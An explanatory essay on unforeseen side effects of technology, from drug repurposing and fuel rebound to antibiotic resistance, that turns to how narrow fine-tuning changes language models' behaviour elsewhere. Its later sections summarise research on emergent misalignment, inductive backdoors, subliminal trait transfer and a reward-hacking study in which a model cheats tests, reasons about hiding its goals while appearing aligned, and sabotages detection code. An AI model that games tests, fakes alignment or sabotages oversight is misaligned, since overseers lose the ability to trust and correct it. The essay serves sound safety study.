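The telephone is a weaker example of an unforeseen use than radio or the laser. Rosenberg points out that the title of Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 patent described an improvement in telegraphy, and that people first saw the telephone as a business instrument for exchanging specific messages. But in March 1878 Bell wrote to investors about a network of wires connecting homes, shops and factories through a central office, roughly what telephone companies later built.

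Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal" and says he deliberately picked many of the century's most important innovations. Inventions that outgrow expectations are especially likely to get onto such a list, so the list makes forecasters look more timid than they were, while a list of disappointments would make them look too optimistic. Rosenberg also mentions one such disappointment, the Concorde, which flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers billions.

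### How often drugs find new uses

In *Measuring Exaptation and Its Impact on Innovation, Search, and Problem Solving*, Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio (2017) counted exaptations among drugs instead of relying on anecdotes. In biology, "exaptation" refers to a trait that comes to serve a function it did not evolve for. Drugs suit such a count because regulators approve each one for a stated use, doctors may then prescribe it for others, and databases record both.

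A sample of 83 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 1998 to 2000 entered the market with 151 uses in total. By 2013, a standard reference work listed 430 more, not counting any it classed as ineffective.

The researchers then assessed how far each new use was from the original one. They first used the standard classification of diseases, which is arranged as a tree, and counted a use as functionally new if it was on a different branch. This can misclassify some uses (pain from cancer may appear under cancer), so two coders also examined how each drug worked and judged every case separately. The researchers excluded 26 uses that someone had published before the drug came out. By the stricter, case-by-case method, 179 of the 430 later uses (42%) were functionally new, compared with about half by the tree alone.

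The 42% is the share of new uses that were distant from the original use, whether or not anyone planned them. Andriani and colleagues measured distance rather than intention because intentions are hard to establish. The figure would therefore include a heart drug that a company set out to test against cancer and found to work, but not a closely related use that a doctor discovered by accident. They believe that the distant uses mostly arose without a plan and the nearby ones mostly on purpose, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

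The distant uses were more important. About 20 of the 430 uses were radical, meaning they gave doctors a new or much better treatment for a condition previously treated badly or not at all. All but one of these radical uses were functionally new.

The uses were also very unevenly distributed, like the proteins that drugs bind. The average drug had 2.2 functionally new uses, but 46 of the 83 had none and one, thalidomide, had 45. A German company introduced thalidomide as a sedative in the 1950s and withdrew it after it caused severe birth defects. In 1964 the doctor Jacob Sheskin gave it to a leprosy patient in unbearable pain, hoping to sedate him, and the painful inflammation itself cleared up. Doctors later found that thalidomide also works against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It had more than 50 years to accumulate uses, whereas most of the other drugs had about 15, so its age may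 explain some of its lead.

The reference work lists treatments, so all these uses are beneficial. We therefore can't tell from the study how often people find harmful uses for a technology, though they presumably find them in much the same way, by trying it in many different circumstances.

### How artifacts diversify

People also change the technology itself. The historian George Basalla began *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) with the variety of things people make. He noted that Karl Marx was surprised to learn that Birmingham produced 500 kinds of hammer, and he compared the 1.5 million species biologists had described with the 4.7 million patents the United States had issued since 1790.

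He argued that need cannot explain this variety, since people could get by with far fewer hammers. In his account, every new artifact is a modified version of an earlier one. Barbed wire, for example, imitated the thorny hedges that farmers on the American prairie had been planting. Makers constantly produce variations, for profit or for fun, and society keeps a few of them.

Technological change resembles biological evolution, but Kara.Reviews' *The Evolution of Technology* notes that Basalla was careful to mark where the comparison fails. People choose which artifacts to keep, so the process is closer to animal breeding than to natural selection. Alan Dix, who compared Basalla's theory with that of the economist Brian Arthur, objects that Basalla looks at components in isolation and forgets what happens when people combine them. This objection seems right, because nobody could have predicted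 the laser's effect on telephones by studying variations on the laser.

### One model family, 150,000 derivatives

New versions of AI models appear much faster than new kinds of hammers, because copying a model costs almost nothing. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these models, fine-tune them and publish the results.

The largest family of this kind is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models in August 2026. Constellation Research gives the same count and adds that people had been publishing 180 to 210 more every day that year. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives in a statement to Fortune (2026).

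Much of the gap may come from counting different things. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 when it included every model with Qwen in its tags. Qwen is also a family of more than 460 models, so the August count averages about 330 derivatives per model.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, five were fine-tuned versions and the other 13 were quantized, meaning that someone had stored the weights less precisely so that the model would run on cheaper hardware. Only two of the 18 had offspring of their own. Some lines of descent in other families ran to nearly 40 generations.

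Derivatives often had a different listed task (23% of cases) or license (15%) from the model they came from. The license for Google's Gemma models, for instance, forbids some sexual uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the terms too. Gemma derivatives that changed license most often switched to one without such restrictions, which may well break the original terms. Derivatives also had shorter descriptions, about half as long as their parents' on average.

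Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If the changes had been random, each model should have been closer to the parent. The finding suggests that developers tend to change models in similar ways, which fits Basalla's view of technological change as a form of breeding.

These comparisons rest on the labels and descriptions that people attach to their models, so they don't show how much the models' behavior changed. Some of the differences probably come from careless form-filling. The raw count also overstates how many variants matter, because a quantized copy usually behaves much like the original and about half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. Still, the developer of an open model cannot test or recall the hundreds of variants that others make from it.

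### The rebound effect

People may use a technology more than its designers assumed, even if nobody modifies it or finds a new use for it. Suppose engineers reduce the fuel that cars burn per kilometer by 25%. Cars would use 25% less fuel in total if people drove as far as before, but each kilometer now costs less, so people drive more. The rebound effect is the part of the expected saving that this extra use cancels.

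Its size depends on the elasticity of distance with respect to cost, which is roughly the percentage by which distance changes when the cost per kilometer rises by 1%. Take an elasticity of −0.2, and suppose that fuel is the only cost that varies with distance. Then:

distance = 0.75^(−0.2) ≈ 1.059 times the old distance

fuel = 0.75 × 1.059 ≈ 0.794 times the old amount

Driving rises by 5.9%, so the fuel saving is 20.6% instead of 25%. The rebound is the missing 4.4 points as a share of the expected 25, or about 18%. The elasticity would have to be −1 to eliminate the saving. If driving were more elastic than that, better engines would increase total fuel use, which economists call "backfire".

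Measured rebounds for cars are about this size. Dimitropoulos, Oueslati and Sintek pooled 1,120 estimates from 74 studies in *The rebound effect in road transport* (2018). The average rebound was about 10 to 12% in the short run and 26 to 29% in the long run, when people have had time to move house or change jobs. At the long-run rate, the 25% improvement would save about 18%. The estimates varied a lot, partly because researchers measured the response in different ways.

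These figures cover only the extra driving. The 2016 version of *The rebound effect in road transport* notes that there are also indirect and economy-wide effects. For example, a driver who saves money on fuel might spend it on a flight. Those effects are much harder to measure, but Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016) conclude in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* that existing research gives little support to the idea of backfire. They add that economists still understand the economy-wide rebound poorly, especially where efficiency leads to further inventions.

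People do the extra driving in a rebound because they benefit from it, so a policy can save less fuel than its designers hoped and still leave people better off.

### Safer cars and riskier driving

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about safety. In the 1960s the United States had begun to require seat belts, padded dashboards and other devices in new cars, and engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Peltzman used data from before the rules to predict how many people would have died afterwards without them, and got about the number who actually died. He concluded that drivers who felt safer took more risks, which offset virtually all of the devices' effect on deaths. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians died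 and there were more nonfatal accidents.

Later evidence suggests that riskier driving does not fully offset the protection from safety devices. Crandall and Graham (1984) found some riskier driving, but its effect was much smaller than that protection. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states, which introduced seat belt laws at different times. They found that seat belts reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers were more careless.

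Drivers seem unlikely to offset the full benefit of seat belts by driving less carefully. The US road safety agency estimates that a lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45%. To cancel that, belted drivers would have to get into about 82% more crashes of the same severity (1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.82). For Peltzman's whole package of devices, a 20% increase would have been enough, which is easier to believe. Even a small increase in crashes would be bad for pedestrians, because seat belts don't protect them.

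Peltzman's method also assumed that old trends would continue. Deaths per mile had been falling for decades before the rules, so a slightly different guess about how fast they would have kept falling changes the result. His general idea that people respond to safety devices still holds, but researchers have to measure how large the response is, and for cars it seems modest.

### When the response creates a new problem

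Riskier driving reduces the benefit of a seat belt. The revenge effects Edward Tenner described can go further and replace the old injury with a new one. He traced them to how devices interact with real people in real situations. Hard helmets in American football are a good example.

Football helmets protected the skull so well that players began to tackle with the top of the head, which sends the force of the collision into the neck. The surgeon Joseph Torg and his colleagues kept a national register of neck injuries and recorded 34 players permanently paralyzed in all four limbs in 1976. That year the high school and college authorities banned head-first hits. The number fell to 18 in 1977 and 5 in 1984.

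Better coaching may have contributed, but the timing points strongly to the ban. Players could keep the helmet, which still protected the skull.

### Bacteria that adapt

Antibiotic resistance can develop without anyone deciding to adapt. In any large population of bacteria, a few cells may carry a gene that lets them survive a drug. The drug kills the others, the survivors multiply, and the next infection starts with a larger share of resistant cells. Bacteria can also pass such genes to one another, even between species.

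Nobody intended bacteria to become resistant to penicillin, but Alexander Fleming, who discovered the drug, warned about it in his 1945 Nobel lecture. Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcus infections resistant to penicillin at one London hospital rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948.

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, gives the most complete estimate of the death toll. It estimates that resistant infections contributed to 4.71 million deaths in 2021, and that 1.14 million of those people would have survived if the same bacteria had been treatable with the usual drugs. It forecasts that the second figure will reach 1.91 million a year by 2050. Since 1990, deaths among children under five have fallen by more than half, while deaths among people over 70 have risen by more than 80%. The totals come from statistical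 models because many poor countries collect little data. In October 2025, the World Health Organization reported that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant.

The 1.14 million deaths are those that would have been avoided if antibiotics always worked, not deaths that antibiotics caused. Without antibiotics, most of those people would have died anyway, along with many millions of others. Resistance is more like a rebound than a revenge effect, because it cancels part of a very large gain. But a rebound tends to level off once people have adjusted, while resistance can keep growing for as long as doctors and farmers use the drug.

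Doctors can slow it down by using several drugs at once. Suppose that an infection contains a billion bacteria and that one in 100 million resists drug A. Then about ten cells survive treatment with A. If one in 100 million also resists drug B, independently, then:

expected number resisting both = 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷

So the chance that even one cell survives both drugs is only about one in ten million. This is a main reason doctors treat tuberculosis with a combination of drugs. As with off-target binding, the assumption of independence can fail, because some bacteria pick up a single piece of DNA that carries resistance to several drugs. A combination of those drugs then works no better than one.

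### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

Each side effect described so far came from one technology and whoever adapted to it. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that large systems also produce accidents through the way their parts interact. He thought that serious accidents were inevitable, even if rare, in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to stop and think. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

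His main case was the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. It began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped while workers were clearing a blocked filter. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as it should, but then stuck open. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went off, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal, not its position. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back their flow because another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

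Each of these faults was minor, and the operators' actions made sense given what they could see. Perrow did not think more safety equipment would solve the problem, because every addition creates new interactions. He also thought an organization would struggle to manage a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires operators to be free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions immediately.

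The sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed that Three Mile Island was an accident of this kind. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned in writing that operators needed new instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. So someone had anticipated the accident, and ordinary good management might have prevented it.

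Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because he gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, and people who already know which systems have failed may rate those systems as more complex. But his practical advice doesn't depend on accidents being inevitable. More slack in a system gives its operators more time to notice that they have misunderstood it.

### Changing the device or changing the response

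The right remedy for a side effect depends partly on whether it would still occur if people didn't change their behavior. Children would still have suffocated in latched refrigerators, so the remedy was a different door. The rebound occurs only because people drive more when driving gets cheaper. A still more efficient engine would make driving cheaper again, so a fuel tax would work better. In the earlier example, a tax that raised the price of fuel by a third would bring the cost per kilometer back to its old level (0.75 × 1.333 ≈ 1), and the country would get the full 25% saving. Drivers would lose the benefit of cheaper travel unless the government returned the money another way.

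Tests before release can catch many faults in a device, but the response to it may take years to develop and may depend on how many people use it. No clinical trial of penicillin could have measured how common resistance would be after a decade of worldwide use. Makers and regulators can watch for such effects only after release, which is difficult if the product has since turned into thousands of incompletely documented versions.

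Choosing the wrong remedy can cause deaths. In 2010 the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin changed the pill to make it harder to crush for snorting or injecting. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but the change did not treat anyone's addiction, and many people who were addicted switched to heroin. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) found that heroin deaths then rose faster in American states where more people had been misusing OxyContin before the change.

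## How training an AI system on one task changes its behavior elsewhere

Breeding chickens for growth also changes their health, because some genes affect both. The overlap is even greater in a language model, since the same billions of weights produce its computer code, its medical advice and its answer to "Who are you?" When developers adjust those weights to improve one kind of answer, they usually change others too. Since 2025 researchers have found strange cases of this, such as a model that was trained to use outdated names for birds and then described the telegraph as a recent invention.

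### Why training spills over

The training objective scores a model only on the training examples, so two models that do equally well on those get the same score, however differently they behave elsewhere. A model with billions of weights can fit a few thousand examples in an enormous number of ways. Which one results depends on the model's starting weights and on how the training procedure changes them.

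For a single small training step, a formula gives the effect on other inputs. Let L(x) be the loss on a training example x, and let f(x′) be the model's output on some other input x′, for instance the log-probability of a particular answer. The gradient ∇L(x) is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step subtracts a small multiple η of this list from the weights. The output on x′ then changes by about:

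Δf(x′) ≈ −η ∇f(x′) · ∇L(x)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The change is zero only if that sum is zero, meaning the two gradients are orthogonal, or at right angles.

Take a model with two weights, whose output is w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂. The training input has the features (1, 0), and another input has (0.6, 0.8). The trainer wants to raise the output on the first input by 1. The gradient of the output is just the list of features, so training adds 1 to w₁ and leaves w₂ alone. The output on the second input, which never appeared in training, rises by:

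0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6

An input with the features (0, 1) would not have changed at all, and the output on (−0.6, 0.8) would have fallen by 0.6.

A different weight change would have avoided the spillover. Adding 1 to w₁ and any amount b to w₂ raises the first output by exactly 1, so every value of b meets the objective equally well. With b = −0.75, the second output stays the same. But nothing in the objective favors changing w₂ unless the second input is among the training examples, and the change without spillover is also larger (√(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 units long instead of 1).

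Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that training language models on bad medical advice made them harmful in general more easily than it made them harmful only in medicine. To limit the harm to medicine, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects.

The formula gives a reason to expect some spillover almost everywhere, but no reason to expect it to be large. Two directions chosen at random in a space with a billion dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.00003, compared with 0.6 in the example. A language model's gradients are not random, because any two questions in English rely on some of the same weights, but the formula alone doesn't show how large their overlap is or whether it is positive or negative. The formula also applies to only one small step, whereas fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps, during which the gradients change.

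### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned the holes. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they went against what developers and users want from an assistant. Some praised the idea of AI enslaving humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Researchers now use "emergent misalignment" for any broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow task.

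Betley and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they trained a model on secure code, and it stayed harmless, so fine-tuning on code alone was not the cause. In the second, they kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model also stayed harmless, so the effect of the same code depended on whether the user had asked for it to be insecure.

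The rate dropped from 20% to about 6% on a broader set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance. Smaller open models also showed weaker effects and often gave incoherent answers.

Other researchers later got large effects from data that look much less alarming. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder music. Its average misalignment score rose from 0.03 to 0.49 over five training runs. That average combines four different tests: a quiz about common misconceptions, Betley's eight questions, and two scenarios in which the model could disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague. The model had no tools in these scenarios, so the researchers measured only what it wrote.

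The damage was easy to repair. A second round of fine-tuning on 2,000 examples lowered the average to between 0.05 and 0.08, and it hardly mattered whether the examples contained correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions.

### Old bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on names for 208 bird species from John James Audubon's nineteenth-century *Birds of America* that are no longer used. The model behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century in about 60% of its answers to unrelated questions. For example, it said that the United States had 38 states, which was last true in 1889. Models fine-tuned on modern bird names did not do this.

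Training on harmless material, such as archaic bird names, can also spill over into other behavior, and this can be used to make a model behave badly. The same researchers trained a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, each harmless by itself, such as a liking for Wagner. The model took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for both results. During pretraining, a model has to learn to imitate all kinds of characters in order to predict text written by all kinds of people. Fine-tuning then narrows down which character the assistant is. Each example of the assistant responding to a request makes it more like the sort of character who would respond that way. People who use Audubon's names mostly lived in his century, and people who slip security holes into someone else's code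 are more likely than others to be malicious.

This works like updating on evidence:

new odds of a character = old odds × (probability that this character gives the answer ÷ probability that the usual assistant does)

Suppose the odds that an assistant is malicious start at 1 to 999, and that a malicious assistant would write insecure code in 50% of its answers and a competent, honest one in 2%. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds by 25, so after three of them the probability that the assistant is malicious is about 94%. Real training moves much more slowly than this, but the arithmetic explains the result of the control in which the user asks for insecure code for a security class. An honest assistant would also supply the code in that case, so each insecure answer barely changes the odds.

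Measurements inside models support the idea. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o in which Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that controls emergent misalignment. The model became more harmful when they strengthened the pattern and less harmful when they suppressed it. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes similar patterns for other character traits. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be lopsided, because patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make researchers more likely to find them.

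The persona explanation is easier to apply after the fact than in advance. Someone who writes insecure code might be malicious, careless or joking, and these characters would answer other questions differently. Tagade and colleagues doubt that the trained models have adopted any coherent character. They asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times, and most of the misaligned models gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. The models' ability to tell their own writing from another model's also fell to about chance in nearly every case. The researchers conclude that the training breaks down the original character instead of installing an evil one. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception, since it still described itself consistently unless asked to reply in computer code.

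### Numbers that carry a preference

Subliminal learning is harder to explain in terms of characters. Cloud and colleagues (2025) started with a "teacher" model that had some trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When the trait was a preference for owls, the student named the owl as its favorite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

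Misalignment could spread the same way. In one experiment, the teacher had become misaligned after being trained on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the student's training data, but nearly 10% of the student's answers to open questions were still misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers probably do not contain a code that any reader could learn. The two-weight model shows how it can work without one. Let (1, 0) now be the request for numbers and (0.6, 0.8) the question about animals. Making the teacher love owls shifts its weights by (0.6, 0.8), which raises its owl output by 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Its output on the request for numbers rises too, by 0.6. The student started with the same weights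 and learns to copy this output, so its first weight rises by 0.6. Its owl output then rises by:

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

The student picks up over a third of the preference without seeing an owl. The overlap of 0.6 is multiplied by itself because it applies once when the teacher's preference affects the numbers and again when the numbers affect the student. A number multiplied by itself cannot be negative, so the student cannot end up disliking owls. If the student had different features, the two overlaps would differ, and their product could be positive or negative.

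Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if a teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher takes a small training step, then a small step toward copying any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student in the direction opposite to the teacher's step. The proof does not cover the many experiments in which the teacher got its trait from an instruction instead of from training.

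The effect also disappears easily. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested it in open models using LoRA, a cheap and common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and adds a correction with a limited number of independent directions, called its rank. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights instead, and they did not find it in Meta's Llama 3.1.

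The student's system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation, mattered as well. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, with a prompt that introduced the student as Qwen, one that introduced it as ChatGPT, or none. They then tested it with each of the three. At rank 8, this was the share of answers that mentioned a wolf:

| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
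| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The rate before training was 8.9%. Transfer was strongest when the training and test prompts matched. The roughly 18% in the other two cells of the last column is probably not transfer, since the rate is about the same whether the model trained with the Qwen prompt or with none. The trait therefore seems to depend on the words present in training, and a developer who tested the model with a different prompt could easily miss it.

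Calling the effect an "artifact" may be too dismissive. Many developers use LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not publish. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) links the effect to regularization, a family of techniques that restrict how training can change a model. Limiting LoRA's rank is one such restriction, though Nief and colleagues found that too low a rank also weakens the effect. Researchers have not agreed on the mechanism. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites separate papers that describe it as copying a "steering vector" and as drifting toward the trait.

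### Hidden leanings in ordinary data

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) proposed a broader explanation, which they call log-linearity. In their account, an instruction such as "You really love owls" shifts the log-probability of every possible reply in a roughly linear way. It makes replies about owls much more likely, but also slightly changes the relative odds of two replies about tax law. Training on many replies that the instruction would have favored should then have much the same effect as giving the instruction.

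They tested this with preference data, which consist of a request, a better reply y⁺ and a worse reply y⁻. Training on such data makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives the score that they computed for each pair, where s is the instruction:

score = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

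Suppose a model assigns two replies equal probability without the instruction, but with it the better reply becomes 1.2 times as likely as the worse one. The pair then scores log 1.2, or about 0.18. A reader would see nothing about owls in the pair. But if a researcher keeps only high-scoring pairs, the resulting dataset can contain thousands of small biases in the same direction.

Aden-Ali and colleagues found that models trained on preference pairs selected this way acquired the trait, even when the student came from a different base model than the one that computed the scores. The earlier number experiments usually required the two models to share a starting point. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* repeated the comparison with a random subset of the same preference data as a control, and the selected pairs instilled more of the trait.

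The control also shows how artificial the result is, since somebody had to pick the pairs to instill the trait. Leanings in data that nobody has picked would mostly cancel out. But a company that filters its data for another purpose, for example by keeping the replies that one model rates highly, might select for a trait without knowing it.

### Learning to cheat on tests

The experiments described so far fine-tuned models on example text, often with data that no developer would use on purpose. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to normal practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might make the program exit with a success code before any tests run.

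The researchers first taught a pretrained model about such tricks, mainly by training it on documents that described them. They then used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. When its cheating increased sharply, its scores on tests of unrelated misbehavior also rose, although the training had not rewarded that misbehavior. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding its real goals. When they asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

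After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in chats that resembled this training, but it remained misaligned in many tasks where it acted as an agent.

Telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in these tasks worked better. The model cheated as much as before, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. This method is called inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has adopted it for its commercial models. It works like the security-class explanation in Betley's experiment. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying.

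The study does not show how often normal training has such effects. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks, so it cheated far more often than a developer would knowingly allow. But the rewards and programming tasks were real, and the researchers did not train the model to go from cheating to sabotage.

### Good behavior spreads too

In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behavior can spread from one area to others, as bad behavior can (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). They wrote descriptions of 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model invent realistic conversations that tested each trait. They then replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits.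 For comparison, they trained a second model on the normal mixture with the same amount of computing power.

The first model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 rose by 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

A narrower version used only conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly. On one set of programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. But it gained only 3.7 points on Betley's test for misalignment, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

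In the most informative control, the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. Scores did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while rewarding the traits improved scores on seven of them. So the improvement came from rewarding the traits, not from the topics of the conversations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to corrupt their model by fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Its score on Betley's test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because any long run of reinforcement learning might make a model harder to change, whether or not it rewards good traits.

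Outsiders cannot check the main result directly, because OpenAI has not released the training data and many of the evaluations are internal. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own version with open models. They reproduced the core findings on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on two other models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

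There is also some evidence that different kinds of good behavior are only weakly related. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests and found that the average correlation between two tests was only about 0.11. A model that does well on one test is only slightly more likely to do well on another. A training run can still improve most scores at once, but a developer cannot safely infer from a good honesty score that a model does not cheat.

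### Is emergent misalignment just generalization?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that emergent misalignment can be explained without appealing to evil characters. A model applies what it learns from a set of examples more to inputs that resemble those examples than to inputs that don't.

To measure how closely other prompts resembled the training prompts, researchers averaged a model's internal activity on the training prompts before fine-tuning, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 other prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the models gave the most harmful answers to the prompts that had been closest to the average. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 for the original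 models.

That correlation is less precise than it sounds. Li and colleagues grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the noise in individual answers. The harmfulness scores came from another language model, whose ratings correlated with human ones at about 0.6. Small changes to a prompt, such as adding a random word fragment at the end, could also change harmfulness a lot in ways that distance did not predict. A more elaborate measure did better, but they had to fit it to the model's answers after its harmful training, so it cannot be used to forecast the effects of that training.

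Still, the main finding has independent support. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varies from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts how misaligned its answers to each question will be afterward.

Li and colleagues made two further findings that count against the idea of a single evil character. First, rewriting the training data in a different format with the same content, such as turning bad medical advice into computer functions that give the same advice, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. Second, they looked for a common direction of misalignment in a model's internal activity. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction of misalignment reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from a version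 trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

But distance predicts where harmful answers will appear, not whether training will produce any. Secure and insecure code are about equally distant from a question about ruling the world, yet only training on insecure code made models misaligned. Something about the content of the code must explain that difference, and the persona explanation is one candidate. Li and colleagues also tested that explanation by instructing a model to be evil, and found that distance no longer mattered consistently. This shows that fine-tuning differs from an instruction, but Marks and colleagues never said that fine-tuning would change the assistant equally in all contexts.

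All three explanations are guesses about when the gradients in the spillover formula overlap. According to the persona explanation, training on one answer makes another more likely if the same sort of character would give both. On the log-linear view, this happens if the same instruction would favor both answers. Li and colleagues expect it when the two prompts produce similar activity inside the model. Each explanation does best on a different experiment. Only the persona explanation readily predicts that asking for the insecure code removes the harm. It doesn't help identify which lists of numbers carry a love of owls, whereas the log-linear score can pick out influential examples before training. Li and colleagues' explanation accounts for the effect of rewriting advice as code, which should matter little if the effect depends only on what sort of character would give the advice.

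No one has yet used any of these explanations to make a precise prediction across all these cases. The explanations are probably partly compatible, since a model may well use similar internal activity for things that the same character would say.

### Why some habits spread during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning spreads habits that accompany success, much as selective breeding spreads traits through a flock. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing models as collections of computations that gain or lose influence through selection.

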